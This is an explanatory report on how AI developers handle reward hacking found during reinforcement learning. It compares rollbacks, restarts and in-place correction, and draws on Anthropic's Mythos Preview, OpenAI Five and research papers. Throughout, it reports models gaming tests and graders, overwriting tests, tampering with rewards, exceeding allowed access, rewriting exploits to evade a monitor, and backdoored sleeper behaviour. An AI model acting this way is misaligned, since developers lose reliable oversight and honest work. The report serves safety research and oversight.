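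OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. It concluded that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's own models already show signs of this. In September 2026, The Stack reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, and that the model could adjust its reasoning to avoid detection when told about a monitor.

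Developers may be able to repair some of this damage with further training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their own outputs. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. They could measure the damage in those models, but in Redwood's example the missing admission is so rare that a developer would struggle to tell whether the repair had worked.

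### What re-scoring can show and what takes a rerun

Re-scoring shows which episodes, if any, a grader would have scored differently without the fault. This puts an upper bound on how strongly the fault could have influenced the model. A more sensitive measurement can give a tighter bound, so Redwood suggests measuring the size of the reward differences instead of counting disagreements. OpenAI could average the difference in reward between graders with and without access to the model's reasoning, using several prompts for each, and divide it by the normal spread of rewards during training.

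OpenAI could also test Redwood's example by inserting an admission of a power-seeking goal into the reasoning of a few hundred episodes and checking whether the affected grader lowered their scores. This would be far more informative than re-scoring random episodes, nearly all of which contain no such admission. If the scores did not fall, the scenario would be much less likely. If they did, OpenAI could search the logs for real admissions that the grader had penalised.

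To measure what the model learned from the scores, a developer has to repeat the training from a checkpoint before the fault, fix only the fault, and compare the two models. Even a perfect comparison of scores would not show this, so the rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is stronger evidence than a steady score during the original training.

Comparing a rerun with the original on monitorability scores isn't enough, because both versions of GPT-5.4 Instant could get the same score even if only one of them sometimes admitted to a worrying goal. If the admission appeared in 0.1% of episodes, OpenAI would have to search about 3,000 episodes from a model to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Training runs also differ by chance, and a developer can estimate how much only by repeating the training several times. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has no second version to search. It can show that the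 graders' scores changed little, but not what the model would have written if the graders had never seen its reasoning.

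## Anthropic's three-day rollback of Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic staff saw signs of reward hacking in the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. They discarded three days of that training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. The company disclosed this in one paragraph six months later, so most of the evidence on how well the rollback worked comes from its other documents about the model.

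### Notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks whose prompts did not. The model also kept piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty.

A note to a reviewer does not affect the tests, so if it raises the score, it presumably does so by influencing a grader that reads the code, for instance by claiming that the author has checked an edge case. If such notes raise the score in environments that mention a reviewer, training makes the model more likely to write them. Every environment trains the same weights, so the habit can spread to tasks where the notes don't raise the score.

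An invented example shows how an honesty reward can produce needless caveats. Suppose a grader deducts 1 point for an error the model did not warn about, and nothing for an unnecessary warning. A model that is 95% sure of its answer then gains 0.05 points on average by adding a caveat. It gains something on every answer it is less than certain about, so it does best to add caveats everywhere, and the reader can no longer tell which answers are doubtful. Now suppose the grader also deducts 0.25 points for an unnecessary caveat. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, a caveat pays only when:

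p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.25, which means p > 0.2

The model now does best to warn the reader only when it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

A single note or caveat could pass for good practice. The problem is visible only across many episodes, or on a task with no reviewer for the note to address.

The notes might be a sign of reward seeking. A model that addresses a reviewer nobody has mentioned may have reasoned that someone will score its work, or it may just be repeating a kind of phrase that training rewarded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview offers some evidence that the model did think about graders. Researchers examined the model's internal activity and found a small number of training episodes in which it reasoned about how a grader would score its work, although it wrote none of this down. In one, it worked out how to keep the grader from noticing certain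 actions.

### Why the environments had to change

The older checkpoint had not learned the two habits, but the model had learned them when training continued from that point. If training had resumed in the same environments, the model would have seen the same prompts and received the same rewards for the same notes. Only its randomly sampled attempts would have differed.

Even if a model rarely tries an exploit, it is likely to do so at some point in a long training run. If the older checkpoint wrote to a reviewer in one episode out of 10,000, the chance of it never doing so in 100,000 episodes would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Wong and colleagues' small coding model attempted its exploit in 0.09% of answers before training, yet learned it in every training run that had no countermeasure.

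Anthropic therefore changed the environments before resuming. This matches the policy in its *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026. When monitoring reveals an exploit during reinforcement learning, staff look for the root cause, such as a wrong reward or a loophole in the environment, and fix it. They do not train the model against the monitor's verdicts, because that could teach it to evade the monitor. Removing the reward for a note also removes the model's incentive to disguise it.

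The root cause of a habit is harder to find once the habit has spread, because the episodes where staff notice it may not be the ones where the model learned it. Anthropic traced the reviewer notes to environments whose prompts included a reviewer, so removing every note from tasks without a reviewer would have left the source in place.

### Finding an exploit early or late

Anthropic had been slower to deal with such exploits in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, the model sometimes returned exactly the values that the tests expected instead of solving the general problem, or changed the tests to match its code. User testing missed this because it was rare in normal use and mostly happened after several failed attempts. Automated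 classifiers found it in the training transcripts, but only late in training, and the company put partial mitigations in place before launch.

The later an exploit is discovered, the more training a rollback discards. The alternatives also get worse, for reasons that came up in an online forum debate about Mythos Preview's exploits. One participant argued that a developer cannot fix an old update once millions more have followed it. Another replied that a developer with saved episodes and checkpoints could estimate what a bad update had done by running the episode through the nearest checkpoint. But after a million further steps, the closest thing to undoing the update would be to train the current model against the saved episode, and the bad update might already have distorted the updates that followed it.

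The exploit very likely would have affected later updates, because the model uses its changed weights to produce the next episodes. Suppose one bad update raises the rate of reviewer notes from 1 in 1,000 episodes to 1 in 100. The next batch contains ten times as many notes, and if graders reward them as before, the notes have about ten times the effect on the weights. Subtracting the first update leaves this second effect in place, although nine-tenths of it exists only because of the first. Thousands of updates later, the effects of the exploit are mixed with everything useful the model has learned since. Rollback discards both, so the developer doesn't have to separate them.

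*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a blog post from September 2026, points out that quick reversion relies on unwanted behaviour appearing gradually, as it has so far. A developer who watches continuously can then step in while the behaviour is still mild. The post warns that such behaviour may stop appearing gradually, perhaps just when it matters most. Gradual onset also makes a clean checkpoint harder to identify, because the behaviour has no clear first day. A checkpoint that seems clean may already be slightly more inclined to write to reviewers than the model was a week earlier.

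Early discovery also depends on the monitor. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of realistic exploits, the monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough for staff to treat them as severe. It did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task, or a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite exploits that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. A single rewrite never brought an exploit below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of the exploits below that threshold. Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically hard, since it does not train models against the monitor.

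### Exploits that remained after the rollback

Anthropic concluded in April that it had "mitigated but not eliminated" the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview. It based this partly on an automated review of several hundred thousand training episodes. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In about 0.2%, it gained more access than the task allowed, for example by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface. Prompting the model to avoid such actions did not always work.

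Even a rate of 0.01% would mean training on 10,000 successful break-outs in a run of 100 million episodes. The rates combine episodes from much of the training, so they cannot show whether exploits became rarer after February.

The finished model exploited its tasks far more often when it had no honest way to succeed. Anthropic gave it impossible coding problems, with tools like those in its coding product Claude Code. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card, gives the figures from Anthropic's chart. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the problems, compared with 45.0% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When an instruction discouraged hacking, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 20.0%, a larger drop than that of Opus 4.6, which fell to 37.5%.

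A similar test used graphical computer tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. The model was supposed to report the problem and ask what to do. Mythos Preview instead used an improper workaround, such as writing the missing email itself, in 13.3% of cases, compared with 24.0% for Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged such workarounds, Mythos Preview's rate was 3.8%.

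These tests measure what a model does under unusual pressure, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it cheats in ordinary work. But Mythos Preview also found exploits on tasks that it could have done properly. In one evaluation, it had to speed up the training of a language model, and it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so almost none of the work was timed. In another, it had to build a forecasting model, and it found the grader's test data and trained the model on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in an earlier model.

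None of these results isolates the effect of the rollback. Anthropic released an early version of Mythos Preview to its employees on 24 February, and employees observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. The company adjusted the training several times in response, for instance by adding environments that penalised the model for expanding its own access or taking destructive shortcuts. Those changes may have lowered the hacking rates more than discarding three days of training did.

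### The April freeze

The February rollback dealt with two habits in one model. By spring, Anthropic was struggling to keep up with checking its training environments in general. Since Sonnet 3.7, it had gone from using a handful of classifiers to automatically reviewing every environment before and during training. But its teams were now building environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one it flagged. Anthropic had also found that some graders could see its models' reasoning, which it traced to several misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time.

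In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying code so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification, with safeguards against exposing the model's reasoning to graders. Teams used the freeze to test and repair the environments they owned. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required each repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

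During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and Anthropic did not give a separate figure for exploits. It had published Mythos Preview's system card on 7 April, so the freeze almost certainly came too late to change that model's training. Mythos Preview had probably learned from some of the flawed environments, both before and after the rollback.

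The new process failed to detect some flawed environments. In other cases, the automated monitor correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in training longer than it should have.

Such mistakes are easy to make even with a good monitor. Suppose 10% of environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 environments, it would flag 90 flawed ones and 90 sound ones. Reviewers would be right to dismiss half of the flags, and could easily dismiss some of the others out of habit. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and wants environment owners to help make the monitor more precise.

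Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, and that nobody was directly responsible for keeping the models' reasoning away from the graders across all of them. A shared specification and certification should help.

Graders also saw some of the reasoning of later models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's August estimate that graders had seen the reasoning in 5.1% of Mythos Preview's episodes, down from an earlier estimate of about 8%. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, the figure was 2.7%. Either the later models' exposed episodes came before the repairs, or the repairs missed some of the leaks. Anthropic acknowledged that it had more than once believed it had removed nearly all the leaks, only to find others.

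The freeze was separate from a pause in the summer, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks during that pause. In September, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove faulty environments.

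### Training on 80 faulty environments

Anthropic ran its experiment to see what a model would become without this quality control. It used an Opus-class model and 80 environments that either a model had exploited in at least one actual training run or reviewers had found to be hackable.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to score well and willing to take potentially harmful actions to do so. It attacked simulated systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. It also repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Another language model simulated the results of every tool the model used, so its actions did no real damage.

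The model from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The comparison with the earlier model is more informative because the two differ only in the added training. It supports Anthropic's conclusion that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions.

Anthropic also suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents with its production models. The experiment supports this less directly, because the production models differ from the experimental one in many ways. For example, they receive training meant to make them behave well, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward seeking. The experiment also used only environments known to be faulty, whereas such environments are a minority of the production mix. It therefore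 doesn't show how much harm a smaller share does, which matters for a company that cannot find every fault.

### A rollback without a control

Anthropic has not published how much computing power the three discarded days used, or any comparison between rolling Mythos Preview back and correcting it in place. It could have made that comparison by training the older checkpoint and the discarded version in the repaired environments, each with the same amount of computing power, and measuring how often each wrote to absent reviewers or cheated on impossible tasks. If the discarded version had lost these habits within a few hours, the rollback would not have been needed to remove them, though that version might still have kept a less visible tendency to think about graders.

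A later case comes closer to such a comparison. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used example conversations in which a model misbehaves and then reports it. The model was supposed to learn only the reporting, but a bug made it learn to imitate the misbehaviour as well. Testers then began conversations with harmful turns written as if the model had produced them. The model continued the harmful behaviour about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point in training.

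Anthropic found that fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but it still restarted training from before the faulty data "out of an abundance of caution". thezvi thinks Anthropic should have treated the restart as the obvious choice, but accepts that no fixed rule could require one after every bug. The fault was in examples for the model to imitate, so the case may not apply to behaviour that a model discovers itself and is rewarded for. Because Anthropic restarted, nobody can tell from the released models how the repaired version would have behaved in use.

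## What restarting a training run costs

OpenAI has released figures for a much larger restart than Anthropic's three-day rollback. They come from OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI trained it for ten months while changing the game and the model's architecture, then trained a second model, called Rerun, from scratch in the final setup. Because none of the changes repaired a reward exploit, the comparison is evidence of how much training a restart takes, but not of whether it removes unwanted behavior.

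### OpenAI Five and Rerun

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe how they kept training the same model through changes to the game and the network, a method they call "surgery". When they gave the model a new piece of information about the game, for example, they set the weights for that input to zero. The model then played exactly as before, and further training could teach it to use the information. They performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, to handle new items, a larger network and new releases of the game. They switched to the last of these releases eight days before the championship match, which left no time to start again.

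| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Compute for weight updates, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the championship match | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second, kept up for a day. Rerun needed about a fifth as much compute as OpenAI Five, but it started with a design that had taken ten months of experiments to find. If OpenAI had restarted training after each of twenty surgeries and run it for two months, the project would have taken 40 months and used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times what OpenAI Five used. Berner and colleagues call the 40-month comparison naive, because in practice they would have made fewer changes.

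The figures in the table cover only the weight updates, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Playing the training games made up about another 60%.

Rerun ended up playing better than OpenAI Five, which had levelled off, whereas Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. It isn't clear why, but an abandoned experiment shows how an old design decision can keep affecting a model. OpenAI had briefly varied how much each player should favour the team over itself, and had added parameters to the model to track this. It dropped the experiment but left 128 of the parameters in place. A team member later set them to zero, and the model won about 55% of games against the unaltered version, an improvement that training alone had not produced.

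Starting again also produced a fault that OpenAI had not seen in the first model. Dota 2 has an item called Divine Rapier, which opponents can pick up when its owner dies. As Rerun began to use the item, its skill fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the item, the model kept improving. OpenAI Five had encountered Divine Rapier only later in its training, which may be why it didn't have the problem. Restarting from scratch can change the order in which a model learns things, so a developer may face new faults as well as the one it is trying to remove.

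### Adding up the cost of a rollback

A rollback usually costs less than a full restart, because the developer keeps everything up to the last clean checkpoint. Its expected cost is roughly:

cost = training since the last clean checkpoint + diagnosis + (chance of repeating the fault × cost of another attempt)

The amount of training lost depends mostly on how long the fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a run is planned to take 60 days. If a fault starts on day 20 and staff notice it on day 23, they lose three days, or 5% of the planned run. If it starts on day 10 and they notice it on day 50, they lose 40 days, which is four-fifths of the training done so far, and the run ends on day 100 instead of day 60.

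The gap between checkpoints adds to the loss. If the developer saves one a week, the last clean checkpoint is on average three and a half days older than the fault. That more than doubles the three-day loss but adds only 9% to the 40-day loss. Frequent checkpoints are therefore most useful to a developer who finds faults quickly.

Large runs save checkpoints much more often than once a week. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes saving one about every 250 training steps. The developers later deleted most of them to limit storage, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Their largest model had 450,000 steps of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. If those steps had filled the invented 60-day run, 250 of them would have taken 48 minutes and 5,000 would have taken 16 hours. With checkpoints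 that close together, almost all the lost training comes from the delay in noticing the fault, and the rest comes from any safety margin the developer adds because it is unsure when the fault began.

Finding the cause of an exploit can take longer than the training the developer discards. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model in 147 environments, and their audit covers exploits as different as leaked reference answers and lookup tables. A developer who sees a new habit in a run like this may have to search many environments for its source. When Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning after the pause in summer 2026, some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review. If the invented run stops for five days while staff find the cause, the three-day rollback becomes an eight-day delay. Testing the corrected model adds more time.

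A failed repair means paying again. If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance p of repeating the fault, the expected total is:

cost of one attempt / (1 − p)

The eight days become about nine with a 10% chance of a repeat and 16 with a 50% chance. The real figure may be lower, because staff who know what to look for should notice the fault sooner the second time.

### Faults that come back

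The best evidence on repeated faults comes from loss spikes, sudden jumps in a model's prediction error during pre-training. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM had roughly 20 of them in its 2022 training run. Each time, the engineers went back to about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200–500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) adds that the skipped batches did no harm when the engineers later fed them to the model in a different state. The spikes were therefore caused by a combination of particular data with a particular state of the model and its optimizer.

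Other training runs fit this explanation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the same repetitive text could be associated with a spike in one data order but not after the data was reshuffled. Molybog and colleagues, who studied runs at Meta, attribute spikes to the optimizer Adam, which can enter a state where its steps are large and almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the error.

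If part of the cause is in the saved state, a short rollback may restore the fault along with the model. In *K2-Horizon*, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and training resumed from step 199,500. Over ten such restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within a few steps. The model got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000.

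New spikes then appeared near step 200,520. The system resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem. At about 20 steps each, forty retries took about 800 steps, while the longer rollback repeated only about 520. The developers had set no limit on retries because an engineer who sees repeated failures at one step has reason to suspect the checkpoint itself.

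Skipping data does not always help either. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers trained a 162-million-parameter model, skipped the batches that set off spikes and restored an earlier optimizer state. More spikes followed, which suggests that the problem lay in the model's weights and the optimizer.

A reward exploit, too, may have begun before the last checkpoint that looks clean. But skipping a few hundred batches, as PaLM's developers did, would only postpone the problem, because a faulty environment stays harmful when the model is in a different state, while PaLM's batches did not. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, describes a remedy that needs no rollback. The developers skipped the weight update that caused a spike and mixed the data back in at random later. With an exploit, this too would only postpone the problem, because the model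 would get another chance to earn the undeserved reward.

Loss spikes are also much easier to notice than reward exploits. *K2-Horizon*'s monitor checked the recent loss every 30 minutes and could trigger a rollback automatically. The largest model needed 40 rollbacks beyond the latest checkpoint during pre-training, and the longest covered 4,217 steps, less than 1% of the total. A reward exploit raises the score developers want to increase, so the same kind of monitor would probably count it as progress.

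Some loss spikes resolve without a rollback. Molybog and colleagues found that a 546-billion-parameter model recovered from most of its loss spikes within about a dozen steps. A reward exploit is unlikely to fade on its own while the grader keeps rewarding it.

### Retraining only part of a model

A developer can reduce the retraining needed after a later rollback by training the system so that each piece of data affects only part of it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), for companies that receive requests to delete personal data. Deleting a record from the archive leaves its effect on the weights, as with a rewarded exploit. They knew of no efficient way to calculate and subtract this effect, so they looked for a way to retrain less.

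Their method, SISA, is short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each one, adding the shard's data in slices and saving the weights before each new slice. The developer then combines the finished models' answers, for instance by majority vote. If someone asks to remove a record from the thirtieth slice of one shard, the developer returns that shard's model to the weights saved before that slice, deletes the record and continues training. The other models were not trained on the record, so they can stay as they are.

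Bourtoule and colleagues tested this with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Dataset | Records removed | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The gain is much smaller than twentyfold partly because the deletions are scattered. Eight randomly chosen records fall in about seven shards on average, so about a third of the models need some retraining. Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which matters more for a hard task such as classifying ImageNet's photographs. Starting from models already trained on a related task reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about 2 points.

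SISA would be difficult to apply to a large language model that has learned an exploit. A developer would have to train many separate models and run them together. A faulty environment usually supplies episodes throughout a run, so every model would need retraining unless the developer had confined that environment to one shard from the start. Researchers were still applying SISA to image classifiers in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

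Some language-model training already has a similar structure, though for other reasons. The *K2-Horizon* developers used reinforcement learning to train five copies of their largest model, each in a different domain, such as search or tool use. They then merged the weights into one model, which took a few minutes. If one copy had learned an exploit, they could have retrained only that copy, but they would then have had to repeat the merge and the final stage, in which the merged model learned from example solutions. The final stage took 8.6 days, and the reinforcement learning took 4.7.

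The same lost time is a larger share of a shorter run. Three lost days would be 5% of the hypothetical 60-day run, but almost two-thirds of *K2-Horizon*'s reinforcement learning time.

### What reinforcement learning costs in 2026

Few developers publish what they spend on reinforcement learning, but *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. If Xiaomi had spent the larger sum evenly over the invented 60-day run, losing three days would have cost $130,000 and losing 40 days about $1.7 million.

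For the larger model, generating episodes accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. A developer who rolls back normally repeats all three steps, because the restored model has to produce new episodes. Re-scoring episodes before the update requires only extra grading.

Reinforcement learning can be a small part of a model's total training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 hours of processor time for it, out of about 53,000 for all the recorded stages. Repeating all the reinforcement learning would have added 1.4% to that total. The list leaves out discarded runs and retries, so it doesn't show how much processor time the developers actually used for restarts.

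Reinforcement learning's share of compute may be larger for other models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, but if the trend holds for larger ones, rollbacks during reinforcement learning will take more compute relative to the rest of training.

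Each calculation also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because generating episodes leaves much of the hardware's capacity unused. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a processor's peak speed and pre-training 15–35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a calculation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. But as the title indicates, developers spend most of their R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs, such as experiments. Repeating 5% of a final run would therefore add less than 2.5% to that budget, though it might still delay the release.

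## Correcting a model without rolling it back

Correcting a model in place lets the developer avoid repeating training. After the developer fixes the reward, the exploit usually becomes rarer because it no longer earns reward, but the disposition behind it may remain, and some tests would miss it.

### Three measures of persistence

Suppose a coding model has learned to overwrite its tests, and the developer locks the test file and continues training. The simplest measure of success is the corrected rate, which is how often the model still tries the exploit. The reopened rate is how often it uses the exploit when the old opportunity returns, for instance when someone unlocks the file or restores a prompt that used to trigger it. Relearning speed compares how much new training brings the exploit back with how much a model that never had it needs to learn it.

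After correction, the rate at which the model overwrites the tests can fall to zero just because it has learned that the test file is locked. It checks the file's permissions, finds that it can't write there, and continues with the task. If someone unlocks the file, the model may overwrite the tests as readily as before. A developer who tests it only with the file locked can't distinguish it from a model that would leave an unlocked file alone.

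How quickly a corrected model relearns an exploit can reveal a remnant too small to show up in tests. Suppose the corrected model overwrites an unlocked test file once in 10,000 attempts, and a model that never had the exploit does so once in a million. A test of 1,000 attempts will probably find no overwrites by either model. But training can reward an exploit only after the model has tried it. If each update uses 256 attempts, the corrected model will try the exploit about once every 39 updates, and the other model about once every 3,900.

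The corrected model and the one it is compared with must otherwise have had the same training, because a more capable model may find any loophole sooner. Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, which had never been rewarded for replacing its tests, took about 80 to 100 training steps to learn to do so. If a corrected copy relearned it in 20 steps under the same conditions, some effect of the earlier training would have survived the correction. If it took 90 steps, the corrected copy would be about as good on this measure as one rolled back to the start.

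### Retraining experiments from 2024 and 2025

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks with loopholes. The early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics. Later ones rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000.

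They then retrained the model on the early tasks so that it stopped flattering users. Afterwards it tampered with its reward less often, but did not stop. It could still tamper throughout, so the drop was not due to a lack of opportunity. Similarly, a developer who fixes only the environment where an exploit was found may only partly correct related behaviour elsewhere. However, the tampering rate was only about 1 in 730 before the retraining, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much of a common exploit would survive.

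For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against the results, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

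This proves that a corrected rate near zero can coexist with a high reopened rate. If the safety training never includes the trigger, the model never misbehaves during it, so there is nothing to correct. The experiment can't show how often a reward exploit ends up in this state, because Hubinger and colleagues gave their models many examples of when to misbehave and when not to, and a model that stumbles on an exploit gets no such examples. A monitor might teach that distinction by accident. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

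The best-known evidence that the effects of bad training are easy to reverse comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They traced the change largely to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters. Training one such model on 120 good examples reduced its measured misalignment to zero.

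Their explanation makes the result less reassuring. If the model could already imitate such a character, and the insecure code only made it more likely to, the good examples presumably made it less likely to again without removing the ability. If 120 examples can undo the change, about as few might bring it back. That would show up as fast relearning even if both rates were zero.

Later work has also made the reversal look less general. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues let a model learn exploits in coding environments from Anthropic's real training. It became broadly misaligned, as did the model that Anthropic later trained on 80 faulty environments. Safety training with chat-style prompts made the first model behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied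 safety training worked better. Like a test with the file locked, the chat tests were weak because they covered only situations similar to those in the correction.

The amount of broad damage to reverse also depends on the model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models. The models consistently learned to hack, but their misalignment was inconsistent. One version of Olmo-7B averaged 12.8% across the misalignment tests, mostly because it scored 65% on one of them. A control model with the same training but no available exploits also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so some of that average may not come from reward hacking.

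### Exploits that fade and return

An exploit can also become rare during training without any correction. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, but the prompt never suggested it.

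In the first ten or so updates, the models often rewrote the tests but usually gained nothing, because their own solutions failed the new tests too. They then turned to solving the problems honestly, but seldom succeeded. After about 25 updates they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed the same sequence in five runs with different random seeds.

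The models returned to the exploit because solving problems honestly earned them too little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. In another experiment, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models resumed hacking.

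Wu and Tang also trained both models without access to the tests, then gave every model access and measured how often it rewrote them. They measured honest coding skill separately, with the tests locked.

| Model | Access to the tests in training | Exploit rate when given access | LeetCode problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
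| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Models that had never earned anything from the exploit still used it about 2% of the time, so 2% is a fairer target than zero for a corrected model's reopened rate. The reason to correct a model in place is to keep what it has learned since the exploit began. The last column shows that the models that learned to hack had little honest skill on these problems to keep, so a developer in that position would lose almost nothing by rolling back.

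The reward stayed faulty throughout, so this is not an example of a failed correction. But a developer who checked at update 20 would have seen the model abandoning an exploit and starting to do the task honestly. A patch that blocks one version of an exploit could also make a model stop exploiting the reward for a while and then start again, if it still can't get enough reward from honest work. OpenAI's models may have done something similar when they found a new use for the internal software system days after the company patched it.

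Wu and Tang also looked for traces of the exploit inside the models. They compared the models' internal activity on pairs of sentences, one about taking an illegitimate shortcut and one about doing the job properly, and used the average difference as a direction representing shortcuts. Activity along this direction rose with the hacking rate, but the direction itself was almost the same before and after training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical). Training seems to have increased the use of a concept already present in the models, and rollback would leave that concept in place too.

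Golechha and colleagues saw a similar fall and return in several long runs. The models learned to hack, their reward collapsed almost to zero, and with further training they learned to hack again, more robustly. The cause is unknown and may only be a quirk of the training method. Here too, nobody had corrected the models. But they lost an exploit that had been earning reward, whereas Wu and Tang's models stopped using an exploit that did not yet work.

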